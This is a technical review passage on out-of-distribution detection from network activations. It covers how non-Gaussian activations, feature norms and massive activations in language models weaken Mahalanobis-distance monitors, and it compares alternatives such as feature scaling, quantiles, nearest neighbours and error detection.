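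Chebyshev's inequality limits the false-alarm rate of a single neuron. For any distribution with a finite variance, at most 1/k² of the values lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. (Each such value has a squared deviation above k²σ², but the average squared deviation is only σ².) For k = 2 the limit is 25%, compared with 4.6% for a Gaussian. In a layer of 40 neurons, an in-distribution image could lose up to 10 votes on average, instead of 1.8.

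A threshold from a calibration set brings the false-alarm rate back to its target, but it doesn't fix the score. With 40 independent neurons like the sparse one, each neuron that fires adds 9 to the squared diagonal Mahalanobis distance, and each silent one adds 0.11. The chi-squared threshold of 55.8 then flags every image on which six or more neurons fire, which gives 21% false alarms instead of 5%. A calibrated threshold flags images on which at least eight neurons fire, which gives 4.2% false alarms. With either threshold, the test only counts active neurons. An image on which no neuron fires gets the lowest possible score, although this happens for only 1.5% of normal images.

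### The histogram check of 2021

Hashemi and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption behind their monitor. For each of their four datasets, they picked one random neuron in each of three layers and compared a histogram of its outputs with the Gaussian curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. They found the fit very accurate in four of the twelve histograms and slightly off in five. They suspected that the mismatches came more from the estimated means and standard deviations than from the shape of the distribution, and concluded that the outputs seem to be "Gaussian-like". They based this partly on the histograms looking more Gaussian than uniform, but that comparison doesn't rule out skewed or sparse outputs, which aren't uniform either.

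The histograms for three of the four best fits have axes that extend well below zero, in one case to −20. A ReLU can't output negative numbers, so these histograms probably show pre-activations or output-layer scores. The other nine histograms start at zero, and only one of them is among the best fits. This agrees with the 2024 re-test, in which pre-activations worked much better than activations.

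Twelve neurons are also a small sample from networks with hundreds. If 22% of all neurons were far from Gaussian, a random sample of twelve would still include none of them 5% of the time. Histograms mainly show the middle of a distribution, whereas a range test depends on the tails.

With little more work, the engineer can run a more useful check by counting, for each class and neuron, what share of held-out normal activations falls below the interval and what share falls above it. A Gaussian gives about 2.3% on each side. The exponential neuron would give 0% below and 5% above, the sparse one 0% and 10%, and the one with two clusters almost nothing on either side. The digit network produces 240 pairs of numbers, which a program can sort to put the worst neurons first.

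Even if every neuron's activations look Gaussian, the layer's joint distribution may not be. Suppose a layer has 1,024 neurons and the network responds more strongly to some images than to others. For half of the normal images, all activations are independent standard Gaussian values multiplied by 0.80, and for the other half they are multiplied by 1.17. Each neuron still has a standard deviation of 1, and 4.9% of its values lie outside two standard deviations, so neither a histogram nor a count of those values would reveal the problem. A full covariance matrix wouldn't reveal it either, because the neurons are uncorrelated.

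The squared distance, however, averages 655 for the weak half and 1,393 for the strong half. In a Gaussian layer, it would average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45. The Gaussian threshold of about 1,100 would flag nearly every image in the strong half. A calibrated threshold would be about 1,470, and the squared distance of an image with weak activations would have to more than double to reach it.

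### Feature norms in 44 ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein found this pattern in real networks. They wanted to know why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some ImageNet classifiers and badly on others that classify just as accurately. A transformer called SwinV2-B has an accuracy of 87.1%, but at 5% false alarms the distance missed 58.2% of the hand-checked new-class images in NINCO. On a vision transformer with an accuracy of 84.5%, trained with a recipe called augreg, it missed only 31.3%. (The recipe is a tuned combination of altered training images and penalties against overfitting.)

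Müller and Hein compared the feature norms, the lengths of the feature vectors, with what the Gaussian model predicts. If a class has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared norm averages ‖μ‖² plus the sum of the variances, and in a layer with 1,024 features it should stay close to that average. When they drew random feature vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features, the norms varied little, as predicted. The norms for the real training images varied far more, both between and within classes, and had a long tail.

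Müller and Hein also drew quantile plots, which show the tails better than histograms do. A quantile plot shows the sorted values of a sample against those expected from a Gaussian sample of the same size. The points lie on a straight line if the sample is Gaussian, and the ends bend away from the line if extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian. In the three directions they plotted for SwinV2-B, and for another transformer called DeiT3, the tails were much heavier than a Gaussian's.

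The classes also had different spreads. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, as a squared relative difference averaged over all directions and classes. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3, or a typical difference of about 50%. For the augreg transformer it was 0.05, or about 22%. If the activations were Gaussian with the same covariance in every class, chance alone would give only about 0.0015 with some 1,300 images per class, so even the augreg transformer's classes don't quite share a covariance matrix.

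### Why plain images pass as normal

On SwinV2-B, images with small feature norms tended to have small Mahalanobis distances, whether or not they came from ImageNet. To test this connection, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of the OOD images by a constant and left those of the ImageNet images unchanged. The detector missed none of the OOD images when they doubled the vectors, but missed all of them when they halved the vectors. It also missed all of them when they multiplied the vectors by zero, which makes every OOD image's feature vector all zeros.

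A short calculation shows how a vector of zeros can look normal. Write a feature vector as μ_c + e, where μ_c is the nearest class mean and e is the deviation from it. Let M be the squared Mahalanobis distance between μ_c and the origin, and E the squared distance of the original vector from μ_c. If e is unrelated to the direction of the mean, multiplying the vector by a gives a squared distance of about

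(1 − a)² M + a² E.

Suppose M is 500, E is 1,500 and the threshold is 1,100. The detector flags the original image, whose squared distance is 1,500. Halving the vector reduces the squared distance to 125 + 375 = 500, so the image passes. Doubling it increases the squared distance to 500 + 6,000 = 6,500. At a = 0 only M remains, so the zero vector passes unless M exceeds the threshold. Normal images have a squared distance of around 1,024 in a layer with 1,024 features because of random variation, which the zero vector lacks.

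Large differences in norm between classes make this more likely. Classes with long feature vectors stretch the shared covariance matrix, which puts the origin fewer standard deviations from the class means. Müller and Hein attribute the link between norm and distance to these class differences.

Images of a single colour produce activations close to the zero vector because they contain no edges or textures for the network's filters to respond to. In their work on contaminated test sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on 17 kinds of very simple synthetic image, such as black images and noise. A detector fails a test if it misses at least 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the 17 tests on SwinV2-B, although a person would recognise all of these images as out-of-distribution at a glance.

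However, OOD images don't always have small norms. Earlier work reported that they tend to have smaller norms than in-distribution images, but Müller and Hein found that natural photographs of new classes often have larger norms than ImageNet images. A detector that used only the norm would catch plain images but probably miss most of these photographs.

### Scaling every feature vector to length one

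The repair, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its own norm:

x̂ = x / ‖x‖.

For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and dividing (0.3, 0.4) by its length, 0.5, gives the same vector. The engineer calculates the class means and the covariance matrix from the scaled vectors, and scales each new vector before measuring its distance. Only the vector's direction then affects the distance. In the layer with weak and strong images, the scaling would remove the difference between the two halves.

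Scaled vectors can't be exactly Gaussian, because they all have the same length. But samples from a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian already have nearly the same length, so scaling changes little. On SwinV2-B and DeiT3, scaling brought the quantile plots closer to a straight line and lowered the measure of how much spread differs between classes to 0.12 and 0.15.

Averaged over the 44 networks and five OOD datasets, the miss rate at 5% false alarms fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Without the network that improved most, a ResNet50 trained with a contrastive method, the average gain would be 6.6 points instead of 7.6. The paper's main table gives the number of failed tests on simple images for three networks, and it fell to zero on all of them, from 10 on SwinV2-B, 5 on a convolutional network called ConvNeXtV2, and 14 on a vision transformer pretrained on images with captions.

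Scaling helped 41 of the 44 networks. The table shows the miss rates for a few of them, including the three that got worse:

| Network | Plain distance | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B, augreg with different fine-tuning | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L, augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
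| ResNet50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |

The two augreg transformers had feature norms that varied about as little as the Gaussian model predicts, so scaling had nothing to correct and presumably removed some useful information. The version with different fine-tuning started from the same pretrained network and was slightly more accurate, but its norms varied widely and the plain distance did twice as badly on it. You therefore can't tell from a network's architecture or accuracy whether it needs scaling, but a plot of its feature norms on in-distribution data would give a good indication.

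For the ordinary ResNet50, the average combines two opposite effects. Scaling lowered the miss rate on near OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far ones from 32.2% to 43.0%. The length of that network's feature vector seems to carry information about very different images.

Scaling also fixes the problem only partly. On SwinV2-B, the 5% of normal test images that the detector flagged came from 634 of the 1,000 classes with the plain distance and from 728 with scaling. Müller and Hein rightly present this increase as a sign of a better fit. But if the false alarms fell evenly on all classes, the 2,500 flagged images would come from about 923 classes, so some classes still get far more than their share.

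Janiak and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on their 12 transformers, where scaling lowered the average miss rate from 37.2% to 36.0%. Scaling cut the rate from 33.5% to 27.8% on one network pretrained with captions, but raised it from 35.7% to 38.7% on a plain vision transformer. As a compromise, they propose dividing each vector by ‖x‖^β, where a β of 0 leaves the vector unchanged and a β of 1 gives it length one. The best β differed widely between networks and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates the differences in length. Choosing β with a rule that uses only normal data lowered the average miss rate to 35.3%.

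### Extreme dimensions in transformers

Activations in language models are much further from Gaussian. Each layer produces one feature vector, or hidden state, per token. A few dimensions of these vectors can contain "massive activations", which McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, describe as hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at one token position (usually the first), and nearly the same for every input.

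Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through recent open models. By the usual criterion, an activation is massive if it exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median size in the same token's vector. Of the 24 models in their main comparison, 20 had such activations. Here are five of the 24:

| Model | Largest activation | Median size in the same token | Meets the criterion |
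|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | no |

How this affects the mean and standard deviation depends on which tokens the engineer records. Suppose a dimension is 17,664 at the first token of every text and about 3 at all the others, and each text has 3,900 tokens. Pooling all tokens gives an extreme version of the sparse neuron's distribution, with a mean of about 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 283, so the interval runs from about −558 to 573. A later token could have a value of 300, a hundred times the usual one, and still be only about one standard deviation from the mean. The first token of every normal text has a z-score of 62.

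Recording only the first token causes the opposite problem, because the value there hardly varies and its standard deviation is tiny, or possibly zero. For example, the ten largest activations that Chen and colleagues list for Qwen3-8B are all 17,664. This is a multiple of 128, and a common 16-bit number format can only represent multiples of 128 at that size, so rounding would hide any smaller variation. Calculating a z-score would then mean dividing by zero, or by a number so small that the smallest recorded change could trigger an alarm.

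Using a later position in the text is safer, such as the last token, which Min and colleagues used. But massive activations can also occur at delimiters such as punctuation marks. If some prompts end in a delimiter and others don't, the last token could have an extreme value in one group and an ordinary one in the other.

Scaling to length one would not solve this. If a vector of 4,096 activations has one value of 17,664 and the rest are around 3, the extreme value makes up more than 99.9% of the squared length. Dividing by the length then amounts to dividing by that one activation, so it no longer corrects for how strongly the model responds overall.

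Extreme dimensions also distort the covariance matrix. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with large middle-layer activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components can account for 50–90% of the variance in those layers. In models whose activations grew gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, accounting for that much variance took hundreds of components. When a few components are inflated in this way, the Mahalanobis distance barely changes with deviations along them. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates the same effect: adding a few outliers to normal data makes the distance less sensitive to OOD inputs in the direction of the outliers.

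An engineer can leave out the extreme dimensions or treat them separately, but must find them again for each model. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of the language model Pythia-410m that differed only in their random training seed. The three largest dimensions at the affected token were different in every version. They were stable within one trained model, and in a smaller model the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text. Further training can change the size of the extreme values. Chen and colleagues report that the peak in one model rose from 7,648 to 10,240 between an early and a late checkpoint, so a mean and standard deviation computed on the early checkpoint may not fit the later one.

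An unusual value in these dimensions doesn't necessarily mean unusual behaviour either. In the models that McClendon and colleagues studied, every block of layers first rescales its input, so one dimension can grow very large without much effect on what the next block computes.

The problem is unlikely to disappear by itself. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers to test whether this would make massive activations unnecessary, but the models formed them again inside the new channel. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports massive activations in every layer of transformers that generate images, at all the model sizes it examined. However, three of the four models that fail the criterion belong to the newer Qwen3.5 family, whose largest activations stay below 1,000. The largest activations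 vary too much between families for an engineer to guess their magnitude from a model's size.

### Summaries that don't assume a bell curve

Quantiles are the simplest replacement for a mean and a standard deviation, and RangeAD already uses them. For the exponential neuron, the 1% and 99% quantiles are 0.01 and 4.6, so the interval follows the skew, and the activation from an image that silences the neuron now falls below it. For the sparse neuron, they are 0 and 5, and the test no longer flags normal firing. But an interval can't exclude a gap between its endpoints, so it still accepts 2.5 from the sparse neuron and 2 from the neuron with two clusters.

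A mixture of Gaussians can represent such gaps. It describes the normal data as several bell curves, each with its own mean, spread and share of the data, and scores an input by their total density. With one curve at 0 and one at 4, the value 2 becomes extremely unlikely. Hashemi and colleagues suggested mixtures in 2021, noting that they can approximate any distribution to any precision, and the clusters in their 2024 work are a simple version of a mixture. Neurons that are usually silent need some care because a curve fitted to identical zeros has no spread.

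Fitting a mixture to a whole layer takes a lot of data because every curve needs its own covariance matrix. Müller and Hein write that nobody has yet made mixtures work as detectors for existing networks at the scale of ImageNet. Linderman and colleagues came closest. They used one curve per class and assumed no correlations between principal components, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. On ImageNet, this raised the AUROC for near OOD images from 0.793 with a shared covariance matrix to 0.806, and adding a scale factor for each class's overall spread raised it to 0.810. For far OOD images, both versions did worse than the shared matrix, at 0.909 and 0.907 compared with 0.927.

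Nearest-neighbour detectors store the feature vectors of the training images and score a new input by its distance to, for example, the 50th closest one, without fitting a shape to the data. If in-distribution data form clusters, an input in the gap between them is far from even its nearest neighbours. However, storing every vector takes a lot of memory. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 1,024 features, the detector stores 1.3 billion numbers, while the Mahalanobis distance needs about 1.5 million.

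Despite this flexibility, nearest neighbours did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, they missed an average of 48.9% of OOD images, compared with 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the scaled one. Janiak and colleagues also found them slightly worse than the plain distance, at 40.1% against 37.2%. A likely reason is that an ordinary distance between neighbours treats all directions alike, whereas the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to differences in directions where normal images hardly vary. Accounting for those directions correctly seems to matter more than capturing the shape of the distribution.

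Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, return to single neurons but replace the interval with a histogram. The method works as follows:

1. Multiply each neuron's activation by a gradient that measures how strongly the neuron influences the network's confidence, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is the neuron's state.
2. Divide the range into small intervals and record how often the training images put the neuron in each. This gives an estimate κ(s) of how densely normal states occur around a state s.
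3. For a new image, give each neuron the score min(κ(s), r) / r, where r is a density that counts as fully normal.
4. Average the scores over the neurons of a layer and add up the layers. A low total indicates an OOD image.

The histogram can have any shape, so values in an empty gap in the middle get a score of zero. The cap at r also matters for sparse neurons. If a neuron fires on only 10% of images, its activations on those images still count as fully normal if the density there exceeds r, even though the neuron is silent nine times as often.

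The table gives the average AUROC over four far OOD datasets, and for one of them, the scenes in Places365, separately:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, Places365 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 0.946 | 0.870 | 0.731 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.922 | 0.829 | 0.834 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.897 | 0.694 | 0.632 |

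Coverage was the best of these four on average, and nearest neighbours clearly beat the plain Mahalanobis distance, the reverse of the ImageNet results. But on Places365 with CIFAR-100, coverage did much worse than nearest neighbours and the relative distance. We also can't tell from this comparison how much the histogram contributes, because Liu and colleagues also brought in the gradient, which carries information about the network's decision that the other three scores don't use. Like a range test, coverage ignores correlations between neurons.

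Because results depend so much on the network, an engineer needs a way to choose a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict good detectors from eight measurements of the training features, such as how tightly each class clusters and how evenly the class means are spaced. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture and applied it to another, without using any OOD images for the second. The best detector on the predicted shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best available detector than the strongest single fixed choice did. This comparison favours the shortlist because it uses the shortlist's best detector, which an engineer would still have to identify. Still, the result suggests that normal data can help predict which detector suits a network.

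## Whether unfamiliar inputs produce unusual activations

All the tests described so far depend on the first premise, that an image from another source produces activations that normal images seldom produce. Better covariance estimates, quantiles and scaling describe the normal activations more accurately, but they can't help detect an OOD input whose activations are like those of normal images.

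### Unusually large activations in 2021

The best-known evidence that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual activations comes from *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021). *ReAct* recorded the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and plotted each neuron's mean activation. The means were nearly the same across neurons for ImageNet images, but varied much more for photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, with a few neurons having very large means. Scenes, textures and random noise gave patterns similar to those for iNaturalist.

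Sun and colleagues reduced every activation above a limit to that limit, calculated the class scores as usual, and flagged images with low scores rather than images with large activations. For example, suppose a class score is the sum of four activations and the limit is 1. A normal image with four activations of 0.9 keeps its score of 3.6. An OOD image with activations of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.6 has a higher score of 3.9, but the limit reduces it to 1.3.

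Capping activations at the 90% quantile of normal activations cut the average miss rate across four OOD datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.1% to 73.8%.

This is good evidence that the two groups of images differ on average, but it doesn't mean that each OOD image stands out. In the same experiments, whether images looked unusual by Mahalanobis distance evidently depended on the network. On the ResNet50, the AUROC was only 0.424 and 0.418 for two collections of scenes, SUN and Places, but 0.850 for textures. On a smaller network, MobileNet, it was 0.863 and 0.836 for the scenes but only 0.331 for the textures. Familiar objects in the OOD photographs could bring an AUROC closer to 0.5, but they wouldn't by themselves bring it below 0.5.

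### New classes without a new style

The OOD photographs in these tests came from other collections, so they could differ from ImageNet in style as well as in class. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate these two differences. They took 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the larger collection that also contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the new images look much like ImageNet's own. They also removed ambiguous classes by hand.

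The table gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the "normal" images are artistic renditions of known classes, such as paintings, and the detector should rank photographs of new classes as more unusual:

| Score | New classes, other source | New classes, same source | New classes against renditions of known ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
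| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.350 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 |

ReAct lost 0.19 when the new classes came from the same source as the normal images, while softmax confidence lost only 0.05. Yang and colleagues took ReAct's settings from the original experiments, which may not suit all 13 networks. The best of the nine scores they tried reached 0.807, hardly better than softmax confidence. The results in the last column are worse still, because all four scores usually ranked a rendition of a known class as more unusual than a photograph of a new one.

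ReAct showed the same sensitivity to style on a single photograph of an ostrich. It first ranked the photograph as more normal than 99% of the new-class images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, that share fell to 61.4%, although the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence.

They also tried the detectors on five networks with random weights. The detectors scored blurred images as unusual and noisy images as more normal than ordinary photographs, and they performed at chance level on images from new classes. Yang and colleagues regard the response to blur as a failure, since an untrained network has no training distribution. That seems too strict, because blur really does change the images and even random filters can respond to it. The result for new classes is more informative, because it suggests that detecting them depends on what the network has learned.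 RangeAD, by contrast, could detect many anomalies in tabular data with an untrained network.

### A dog that looks like a cat

Training a classifier strengthens features that separate its classes from each other. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that these features don't necessarily separate those classes from other inputs. Detection tests that use the features measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, which isn't the same as whether the input comes from another source.

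Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, where it reached 95% accuracy. Fur or ears could be enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, so the task didn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs. When the network was given photographs of dogs, their feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. In a similar test, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

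*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to confuse new classes with very similar known ones, and with high confidence. Such confusion also fits *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022), which proposes that detectors recognise new classes by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of new ones. A dog has the features that this network associates with cats, so no familiar features are missing.

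A network with three classes is an extreme case because it needs few features, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the feature vectors of both normal and OOD images, then measured how well it separated new examples of the two groups. The oracle couldn't clearly separate the groups on the harder datasets, even though it had trained on OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. In a wider comparison of 12 models, the oracle's AUROC for the new classes of ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95 even with features from the largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

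The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only add up weighted activations. It couldn't separate inputs that lie at the mean from a shell of normal inputs around it, for example, although squared distance from the mean separates them perfectly. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. Still, the oracle beat the best practical detector on every model in that comparison, so the practical detectors were missing information that the features contained.

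### The most useful directions depend on the OOD data

*Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a similar gap between a classifier trained with labels and detectors fitted only on normal data. It used 77 measurements of how a network's output vector changes when some of its internal components are switched off. Across 19 settings, the labelled classifier had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector matched it. The gap was often modest. For four types of document that the network hadn't seen in training, the classifier scored 0.96 to 0.99 and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance 0.86 to 0.94. The gap was larger for newsgroup messages about Mac hardware, where the classifier scored 0.88 and the detectors 0.51 to 0.60.

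Such gaps arise partly because irrelevant neurons dilute the signal. To measure this, Li and colleagues calculated principal components from ImageNet and OOD images together. They tried the top 32, 64, 128 and 256 components and kept whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. The AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

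An engineer can't make this selection without the OOD images. On one vision transformer, the 32 components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance improved detection little or not at all on the transformers.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with inputs that are single numbers. Suppose normal inputs follow a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and OOD inputs follow one with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by their distance from 0, the true mean of the normal data, gives an AUROC of 0.855. Someone who knew that OOD inputs tend to be larger could rank inputs by their value instead and get 0.921. But if the OOD inputs had a mean of −2, ranking by value would give 0.079, while ranking by distance would still give 0.855. A detector that has to work in both cases is therefore less accurate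 in each than one designed for that case alone, even when the distribution of normal data is known exactly.

Normal data can still help identify some of the unhelpful directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier calculated the principal components of the training features, kept those that together covered a fixed share of the variance, and rebuilt each feature vector from them. This improved most of the scores on convolutional networks. On fine-tuned transformers, using separate components for each predicted class worked better.

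Another remedy is to train the network with an extra class for OOD examples. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the OOD examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters or mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

### Altered recordings that look more normal

A dog that resembles a cat leaves the detector close to guessing. Some altered inputs do worse than that, because they score as more normal than the normal data, as the filtered brain recordings did. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* used two datasets. TUAB has labels for normal and abnormal recordings, and CAUEEG has diagnoses such as dementia. The study altered the test recordings in five ways and used the originals as normal inputs. The table gives the range of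 the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC over three versions of each alteration:

| Alteration | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrodes | 0.786–0.851 | 0.845–0.925 |
| Shuffled channels | 0.583–0.775 | 0.604–0.799 |
| Wrong sampling rate | 0.548–0.654 | 0.544–0.640 |
| Fast waves removed | 0.500–0.541 | 0.501–0.519 |
| Slow waves removed | 0.285–0.348 | 0.153–0.263 |

Detection got worse as the high-pass filter removed more slow waves. With the strongest filter on CAUEEG, a random filtered recording scored as more unusual than a random original only 15% of the time. Reversing the score would catch the filtered recordings, but the detector would then accept recordings with different reference electrodes.

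A likely explanation is that the filter removes some of the variation between recordings. Normal recordings differ partly in their slow waves, so the feature vectors lie closer together without them. If the vectors also stay near a class mean, their distances from it are smaller than normal. Suppose slow waves account for 60% of the variance of each feature, and the filter removes that part without moving the mean. The AUROC would be 0.36 for a single Gaussian feature. It would be 0.08 for ten independent features, because nearly every filtered recording would be closer to the mean than a typical original. The measured values are less extreme, as expected if the filter also moves the mean a little.

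In the same study, the likelihoods from a generative model trained on the recordings were also too favourable to simple signals, and were highest for completely flat segments.

A faulty benchmark can also produce an AUROC below 0.5. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, the benchmark wrongly counted a class the network had been trained on as OOD. The AUROC for that class was 0.326, but it was 0.911 when the class was new to the network. This kind of error can't explain the EEG result, because the filtered recordings are altered copies of test data that neither the network nor the detector had been fitted on.

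The filter wasn't designed to deceive the detector. An attacker could also construct inputs deliberately so that their activations look normal.

### Do earlier layers keep the difference?

In the dog example, earlier layers may still contain the difference between dogs and cats, because they keep more detail. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this idea, arguing that small weights shrink some features so much that information about unknown classes is lost. Its method uses the features both before and after this weighting, and needed both for its improved recognition of unknown classes. This is a good argument for monitoring hidden activations instead of class scores, but a weaker one for monitoring earlier layers, because a test of the last hidden layer already uses the features before the output layer's weights shrink them.

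Activations can also carry information about a difference between inputs without taking unusual values. A neuron that detects edges can respond to the outline of a dog just as it does to the outline of a cat. Sun and colleagues found that normal and OOD images were harder to tell apart in early layers, which they attribute to simple patterns that both kinds share. Their method worked best on the last hidden layer.

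The comparisons of layers showed that earlier layers can be better at detecting textures and damaged photographs. Monitoring them is therefore worthwhile if the engineer expects image quality to change, but it may not help detect a new class made of familiar parts.

### Does a normal activation mean a correct answer?

Another reply is that a change to the input is harmless if it doesn't change the activations, because the network's answer doesn't change either. This is partly true. If a blurred image of a cat has exactly the same feature vector as a sharp one, the output layer calculates the same scores and the network still correctly labels it a cat.

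The reply fails for the dog. If its feature vector is the same as a cat's, the network wrongly labels it a cat. As Guérin and colleagues point out, a network can never be right about a new class, because the correct label isn't among its options. Every undetected new class is therefore an undetected error, though a change of style may be harmless even if it goes undetected.

Even for changes of style, the reply holds only if the activations stay the same, because they can change and still be within the normal range. For example, a blurred truck might produce a feature vector typical of cats. The network would then label it a cat, and the monitor would compare it with training images of cats and would not flag it.

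In the EEG study, the activations only weakly reveal one harmful change to the inputs. Recordings sampled at twice the expected rate reach the network stretched out in time. On TUAB, accuracy was 80.5% on the original recordings and 67.5% on the originals and their altered copies together. The two groups are the same size, so accuracy on the altered copies must have been about 54.5%, barely better than chance. Yet the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the originals with an AUROC of only 0.654, and a test with a reasonable false-alarm rate would still have missed most of the altered copies.

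### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should detect wrong answers instead of OOD inputs. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and a perfect monitor rejects every input outside that set. With this target, nobody has to decide how bright a photograph must be before it counts as OOD, and anyone with labelled test data can measure a monitor's performance. Dario and colleagues adopt the same view and call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

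Which monitor looks best can depend on whether the target is the network's errors or OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and OOD dataset. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but not of OOD inputs. The target also affects how an engineer should build a monitor. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified training images out of the boxes, a box monitor without clusters caught an average of 77% of errors instead of 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were still correct.

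Tests based on activations also fall short when the goal is to detect the network's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues measured how well scores separated correct answers from wrong ones when the test images included both ImageNet photographs and new classes. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.659 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.657 for ReAct. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images, on both convolutional networks and transformers. Guérin and colleagues found that ReAct helped most when the target was errors, but they used networks for small images and chose the best threshold for each test. Softmax confidence is therefore the better starting point for an engineer who only wants to catch mistakes on familiar kinds of input.

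*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes checking instead whether the internal features that the output relies on are active. If they are, the input is treated as within the network's scope. If they are absent, the prediction is discarded. This could catch a confident answer with no proper basis, but it would accept the dog, since the dog activates the features that the network relies on to recognise cats.

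OOD inputs and difficult normal inputs both cause errors, so it makes sense to look for each separately. The EEG study tried this on TUAB, using two kinds of rejection. One rejected recordings with low softmax confidence. The other used a separate generative model, which had learned from the recordings without their labels, to reject unfamiliar ones. It set the second threshold on normal data, with a target of 1% false alarms. The table shows how many recordings each method accepted and how accurate the classifier was on them. The mixed data contain equal numbers of original recordings and copies with the wrong sampling rate:

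| Rejection method | Accepted, originals | Accuracy, originals | Accepted, mixed | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Low confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Generative model | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Confidence helped with the original recordings but hardly at all with the altered ones. The generative model did the reverse, and using both gave the highest accuracy on both sets. This supports separate checks for unfamiliar inputs and doubtful answers. It doesn't support the premise that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual activations, because the generative model didn't use the classifier's activations. A second model also needs its own training and computation, and it can miss small changes. The generative model's AUROC was only 0.604 for the mildest removal of slow waves.
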